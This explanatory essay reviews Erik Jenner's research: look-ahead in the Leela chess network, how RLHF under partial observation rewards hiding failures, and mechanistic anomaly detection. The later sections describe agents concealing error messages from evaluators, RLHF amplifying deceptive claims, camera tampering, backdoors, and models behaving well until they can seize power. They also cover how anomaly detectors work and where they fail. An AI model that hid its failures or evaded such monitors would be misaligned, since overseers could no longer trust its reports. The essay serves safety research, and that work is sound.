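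Other heads seem to trace what a piece could do from its new square. Jenner and his colleagues found that the weights of 78 of the 360 heads follow the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked all information leaving that move's target, except to the square the piece came from. In the example, the rook heads could then pass information from h4 only to d4, so the network could still represent the rook's move but not the checkmate that follows from it. They ran the test on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square instead, made little difference.

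The remaining evidence comes from a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given piece of information out of a network's activations. This one copies the structure of L12H12. Write h(y) for the activations at square y, and t for the first move's target. The probe gives each square the score

(U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and it predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't doing most of the work itself.

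In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner told Filan that he wouldn't have trusted any one of these results alone. The probe is clearly about future moves, but it shows only a correlation, and a network may hold information it never uses. The interventions show that the network uses something, but identifying that as a future move requires interpretation. He also said that the effects were uneven, with some puzzles showing none even after the filtering. He thought he could explain many of these away, but accepted that readers might not be convinced. The researchers also had no result in which they inserted a different future move and the network changed its play to match.

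Jenner and colleagues also acknowledged that they couldn't describe the algorithm that carries out the look-ahead, that they studied unusually complex positions, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. Leela's training strengthens the last point, because the network learned to imitate the results of tree searches run with an earlier version of itself.

### The multi-move pattern objection

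Jenner also wrote a more personal post about the project, with the same title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the comments, a LessWrong user called p.b. objected that even "look-ahead" might be too strong a term, because the network could have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves.

Suppose the network learns in training that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It later learns exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network relies on information about h4, so interfering with that information would damage its play, as the paper reports. But it would handle new cases differently from a network that looks ahead. If no bishop had ever blocked such a mate in training, it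 would miss the defence that a network with look-ahead would find by playing through the moves.

Jenner replied that look-ahead and pattern recognition lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the trick for those exact squares only, for its mirror image too, for all rook mates on the h-file, for rook mates anywhere, and so on up to a fully general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as evidence that many different positions share the same mechanism. p.b. answered that the argument needed only some part of the spectrum that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the paper's results, not a sharp boundary.

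p.b. then tried to test the difference. Leela's network also has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A player who finds a forced mate becomes sure of winning, so if Leela picks the right move because it has seen the mate, its estimate should be high. p.b. collected composed chess problems, which people design to be hard to guess, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half. But on the mates it solved, it put the chance of winning at only about 40%, however long the mate was, and on those it missed at about 30%. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from calculation. p.b. granted that Leela might look ahead occasionally, but concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of its success.

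Jenner guessed that many of these problems were too hard for Leela, which got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. The paper's filter was meant to avoid this, because a right answer from Leela is better evidence that it detected the tactic if a much weaker network can't find the move. He thought "ruled out" was too strong, though he found it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead.

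The two therefore roughly agree that Leela's right answers to the composed problems mostly don't come from calculating the mate, but they disagree about whether the same is true of the paper's puzzles. The filter can't settle that, because a larger network may beat a smaller one by storing more patterns as well as by looking further ahead. But if each tactic had its own detector, it would be surprising for one weight in one head to matter so much across many positions. The evidence fits a reusable mechanism for relating future squares to present ones, but doesn't show how far that mechanism extends to tactics unlike those in training.

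Testing a network on unfamiliar positions would be more direct. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) did this with a different chess transformer, trained to imitate games. The network still played legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, but adapted its strategy only partly to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. This is some evidence of general knowledge, but a network can play legal and sensible moves without calculating new combinations.

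### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network to find out how far ahead the effects reach. Patching the square the player moves to on the fifth move often reduced the odds of the right first move. Probes found the seventh move's target square more often than in an untrained network, but their accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit.

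Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. The original finding therefore describes a head specialised for sacrifices rather than one that handles look-ahead in general. But L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares in moves one to three and in moves three to five, which suggests that the network reuses what it has learned at different depths.

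The original paper left open whether Leela considers more than one line. Jenner had tested this informally on a few positions with two routes to checkmate. When he and his co-authors interfered with one route, Leela still rated the position as winning, but when they interfered with both, the rating dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. Cruz tested Leela on 609 puzzles where it gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line.

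This extends the original claim towards search. But the probabilities of all moves have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises its rival's. The experiment shows that Leela processes future moves along both lines, but it doesn't show a step where Leela compares them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into simpler components and measured which ones most affected each move. On average, the two leading moves shared only about 7% of their most influential components, so the network seems to assess them largely in parallel. They also examined a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, and traced signals about the rook's attack from h4 back to g6.

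Cruz acknowledged that none of this could distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. p.b.'s objection could therefore still be right, although the patterns would have to be longer and more reusable than those in p.b.'s example.

### Solutions that the network overrides

Jenner and his co-authors studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (since revised and retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They fed each layer's activations to the network's output stage, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero, to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move.

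Look-ahead still works in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Cutting the key weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases, and the probe found the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The correct lines usually involved a sacrifice, and nearly half ended in checkmate, but in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

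The authors blamed a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. They also ran the search procedure that produces Leela's training data, and it strongly favoured the right move in almost every case. So the training objective would not have favoured the cautious move if these positions had come up.

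The steering result is good evidence that caution contributes to these errors, but it doesn't show that steering only brings out solutions the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Many puzzle solutions involve sacrifices, so bolder play will produce more right answers whether or not the network found them by looking ahead.

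Signs of look-ahead also appear outside the puzzles chosen because Leela solves them, which makes the mechanism look more robust. But finding the mechanism isn't enough to predict the move, because later layers can outweigh it. This fits Jenner's earlier guess to Filan that look-ahead is probably always running to some extent but doesn't always influence the output much.

### Jenner's verdict on the project

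In his post, Jenner gave rough percentages for his own reasons for doing the project. About 35% was to get practical experience of explaining complex algorithms in networks at a high level, which he had previously approached through his theory of abstractions of computations. Another 10% was to give researchers a simple but real example of learned search to study, and 10% was to find out whether such search arises naturally. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and would teach him new skills.

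Jenner judged the look-ahead work a scientific success but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had assumed that finding evidence of search would require understanding the network, but decent evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy to find with very little understanding of how Leela works. He also doubted that a vague, high-level account of a network would directly help with safety, since simpler methods such as probes may find the parts that matter without it.

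Jenner also thought it quite unlikely that Leela combines a general-purpose search procedure with a compact, explicit representation of its goal, although he and his co-authors hadn't looked for this. A network can search using many chess-specific rules of thumb without representing "win the game" anywhere. Safety researchers worry about learned search mainly because a system might have both the general procedure and the explicit goal. If it did, they might be able to find the goal and replace it with a better one.

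One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that reading an AI's planned actions could reveal a plot even if the AI had no explicit goal. Jenner conceded that explicit goals might matter less than his post implied, but thought Leela was an unusually easy case. Chess has clearly defined states and moves, and stronger engines can supply the correct reason for a move, whereas nobody may know for sure why a more general AI acted as it did. Even in chess, he said, the results couldn't show whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing another aim that usually coincides with winning.

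He hoped that others would look for similar mechanisms in language models, which would be harder but closer to what matters. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a much longer plan in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The plan influences the network's actions and can be used to predict them about 50 steps ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that language models plan more internally as they get larger. But even the larger models they tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, seldom plan far ahead when they complete rhyming couplets.

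## What goes wrong when people cannot see all that an AI does, and could its internals reveal it?

People who judge an AI assistant's work often see only part of what it did. The assistant may read dozens of web pages or run hundreds of commands and then show its user a short summary. Standard RLHF treats the user's approval as a judgement of everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this mistake affects training. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and Scott Emmons did the core research. Jenner gave regular feedback and guidance and edited the paper.

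### A judge who has to guess

In the paper's model, a run is a sequence of states, and its *return* is the total reward it earns. The human evaluator doesn't see the states, only observations such as lines in a log. From the observations o they form a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that might have occurred. They then estimate the return by averaging over those possibilities. If Ĝ(o) is that estimate, they prefer o to o′ with probability

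σ(β(Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A larger β makes the evaluator pick the better-looking run more consistently. When β = 1 and the estimates differ by 2, the evaluator picks it 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF assumes that these choices reflect the true returns. If each state always produces the same observation and the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the estimated returns and favours the policy with the highest average estimate, J_obs, instead of the one with the highest average true return, J.

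The paper's main example is an agent that installs Nvidia drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way loses 5 + r points, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure. The evaluator assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure.

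The table sets r = 1 and uses two combinations from the paper's experiments. In one, the CUDA installation succeeds half the time and p_H is 0.5. In the other, it succeeds a tenth of the time and p_H is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True average, success 0.5 | Estimate, p_H = 0.5 | True average, success 0.1 | Estimate, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
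| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the evaluator thinks the agent may have stopped without trying, which would be worth 1, and so rates it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible failure gets its true value of −4, which is lower.

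More suspicion would solve this problem, because RLHF stops favoring hidden errors once p_H exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is five sixths here. In the other case, where CUDA rarely works, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator mistakes the lack of CUDA output for a hidden error. RLHF therefore prefers a CUDA installation that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose the right policy.

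### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and his co-authors named these two failures. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Compared with a reference policy, here the truly best one, a policy shows:

- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs;
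- *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Hiding errors in the first case raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5, so it is deceptive inflation. The pointless installation in the second case lowers the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0, but it also lowers J from 1 to −2.5. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, so the supervisor is well informed but they have no time to plan what comes next.

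The central theorem, which Foote proved, also assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If RLHF's preferred policy is not truly optimal, and RLHF would not choose the truly optimal policy, then RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so this difference must be larger, which means that overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

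The theorem describes what form a failure must take, but not how often failures happen. Its definition of "deceptive" compares averages and doesn't require the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that their model of the evaluator is unrealistic, because people don't calculate expected values over every possible history, but they expected real problems to be at least as bad. The gap vanishes if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the runs and reasons perfectly about it, but such an evaluator would hardly need to watch the runs.

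### What a correct model of the evaluator can recover

If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward function. Lang proved that feedback would then determine the return function only up to a harmless constant and what the paper calls the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that could come from a reward function on states and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Unlike potential shaping, a change within the ambiguity can alter which policy is best.

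The CUDA example has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for one and subtracting 100 from the reward for the other leaves every judgement unchanged. A learned reward function could therefore give a huge bonus for switching off error messages, even if the developers modelled the evaluator perfectly.

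In a companion example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy. By default the log shows only NumPy errors, so silence could mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. A "verbose" option confirms success, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. Standard RLHF goes wrong here at almost any level of trust in a silent log. With a success rate of 0.5 and a 1-point penalty for clutter, the agent skips NumPy if the evaluator gives silent success a probability above 0.3, and clutters the log if the probability is lower. Even so, the evaluator's judgements leave no ambiguity about the values of the outcomes. Runs that the evaluator can identify with certainty are enough to determine the value of stopping after Python, and the judgement of the silent log then determines the value of a quiet success.

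The experiments used these same toy worlds and a simulated evaluator. Lang and colleagues fitted a reward to the evaluator's choice probabilities and computed the best policy for it. In four test settings, standard RLHF never found the truly best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that an ambiguity remained. The experiments check the mathematics, but they don't show that anyone could write down a real person's beliefs. A further theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

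### Follow-up work on limited evaluators

Because nobody could list a probability for every possible history of a complex system, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers knew this, they could treat the evaluators' approval as evidence that grasping is good, rather than as evidence that the hand's actual position is good. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity about what the evaluator values disappears when linear combinations of the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to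 supply the features, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

Experiments with language models fit the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of deceptive positive claims from 20.9% to 84.5% in scenarios where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% where it was negative. The paper concludes that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown, which is true in percentage points, though the proportional increase was larger in the negative scenarios. The result shows that RLHF can reward claims for sounding good, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that people rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. Lang and his co-authors had left out anything that happens after the interaction.

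A more practical response is to examine the whole record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-written models of belief don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They train one model to do the task and another to find deception in the full record, and a fixed checker confirms or rejects each accusation. On a simulated shopping task, this improved success without deception by up to 39.8% over the strongest alternative. Their guarantee holds only if the checker's errors stay small and the penalties for deceiving outweigh the gains. It also doesn't help when the record doesn't show what happened.

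### Looking for an unusual reason

Another option is to look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, proposed a way to do this in November 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the proposal, which was joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The opening example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will record. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera either because it will be there or because someone will tamper with the camera. The prediction is correct in both cases, but for the wrong reason in the second.

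Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, presented the idea to readers who knew about interpretability. He wasn't affiliated with ARC and credited it with the concept. The method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which people are sure that nobody has tampered with the camera, perhaps because they planned every action themselves.
2. Find a description of the model's internal processing that accounts for its predictions in those cases. In a simplified network, this might be a path from "the diamond is safe" to "the camera shows a diamond".
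3. Check whether the same description accounts for each new prediction. If a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond, the network may predict the same image by way of a part that represents the screen. That part never mattered in the trusted cases, so the description fails and the detector flags the case.

The description doesn't have to mean anything to a person. Someone can notice that an unfamiliar part of the network has become important without knowing that it represents a screen, which is why Jenner hoped the task would be easier than full interpretability. The task also differs from spotting unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input in its usual way, and an ordinary-looking plan can contain tampering that no human would notice.

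The simplest detectors only approximate this. They record activations on trusted cases, fit a bell-shaped distribution to them and flag any activations that are too unlikely under it. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) both contain only moderately large values, but their *Mahalanobis distances* from the mean, which account for the correlation, are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because the two activations usually rise and fall together. Such a detector responds to any unusual pattern of activations, whether or not it is related to the reason for the output.

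### Jenner's case and his doubts

Jenner argued mainly that it would be useful for many purposes to know when an AI has produced an output for unusual reasons. A detector could be valuable despite some false alarms, as long as every seriously bad case involved an unusual reason. He gave the example of a company run by AIs, with a human auditor. In honest years, the auditor is satisfied because the company did nothing wrong. If the AIs forge documents, the auditor is satisfied partly because the forgery went unnoticed. A model trained to predict the auditor's verdict might give the same answer in both cases but for different reasons, and a detector could flag the second case for a closer audit.

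This works best when people can check any case with enough effort, because the trusted set can then cover most normal situations. A commenter asked what happens when they can't. If the network has learned only to predict what people will see, its description on trusted cases might fit the tampered ones too. Jenner agreed that he hadn't properly addressed this difficulty. Generalising from easy cases that people can check to hard ones they can't needs something more, possibly interpretability. He also mentioned other possibilities but wasn't confident they would work.

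He was also concerned about a model that behaves well only until it can seize power. Its belief that it can now succeed would be a new reason for its actions. But the pursuit of its own goals could explain both its good and its bad behaviour, and under that description nothing unusual has happened. The method therefore depends on what counts as a reason, and there is no agreed definition. ARC hopes to supply one. It is trying to formalise heuristic mathematical reasoning so that it can define these anomalies mathematically (Filan, 2023).

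### Projects and a software library

Jenner preferred to start with experiments. With Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, he listed a dozen directions in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Several concern test problems, such as detecting *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, or using distinct mechanisms that ordinary training has produced, which may be more realistic than ones that researchers insert. Others concern methods, including *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into simpler components, and causal abstractions, which are close to Jenner's earlier agenda on abstracting computations. The three also wanted researchers to attack the detectors and to test whether a model trained against a detector stops misbehaving or only learns to avoid detection.

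They argued that very few people were working on the problem, and that progress would be easier to measure than in interpretability because a detector either finds the anomalies or doesn't. They also gave reasons not to work on it. Any benchmark with known answers may be a poor stand-in for the real problem. For example, a backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour in training, but a scheming model might misbehave for the first time when it matters. Further training on trusted data often removes a backdoor, but it would be useless against a scheming model because the trusted data is just its normal training data. Real applications may also offer extra clues, such as failed attempts at tampering, that a general method would ignore.

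Jenner's Python library, *cupbearer*, supports these experiments. It gives test problems and detectors a common interface, so researchers can run new detectors on existing problems and existing detectors on new problems. It also includes training and evaluation scripts and some baselines, though "currently not that many". The library is named after the servant who tasted a king's wine for poison. Its code was last updated in January 2025, according to an August 2025 entry on ecosyste.ms.

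### How well the detectors work

The research group EleutherAI ran the most direct tests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). They then trained detectors on easy Alice-like questions and tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

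They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Among detectors that had seen only trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. One that could also study the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94 and 0.79. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

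| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Some of the failures have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule on several other tasks, so there was little to detect. On city populations, the correct answers were almost all "true" in the easy cases and "false" in the hard ones, which could make any detector less accurate. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for sentiment, and detection was still poor.

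It's also unclear whether these detectors find mechanisms at all. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors had partly been recognising the name. If so, they were detecting unusual inputs, which Jenner had distinguished from unusual reasons. Methods that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer should come closer to the original idea. But in EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report, these methods didn't consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations. A version on the group's blog, *mad research update*, adds that activation-based detectors could spot images designed to fool an ordinary vision model, but not those designed to fool a model hardened against such attacks.

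Johnston and colleagues concluded that the techniques may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. Later studies that Jenner co-authored found that detectors based on a model's internals can fail under adversarial pressure.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) noted that work on this problem was still rare, and proposed a method that doesn't use activations. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters and record how each one affects its performance on trusted cases and its confidence in its answer to a new case. If these rise and fall together, the cases probably rely on the same mechanism. If not, the method flags the new case. On image models with backdoors, it averaged 0.93 on a score that combines detection with accuracy on normal inputs, compared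 with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested.

These numbers are much better than EleutherAI's, but the problem is different and probably easier. Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a hidden mechanism must use parameters that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise testers would notice the damage to the model's ordinary performance. That is plausible for a backdoor that someone has added to a skill the model had already learned, but less so for a model that uses the same planning ability to behave well and to deceive. Jenner had worried about this second case, where good and bad behaviour might share a reason.
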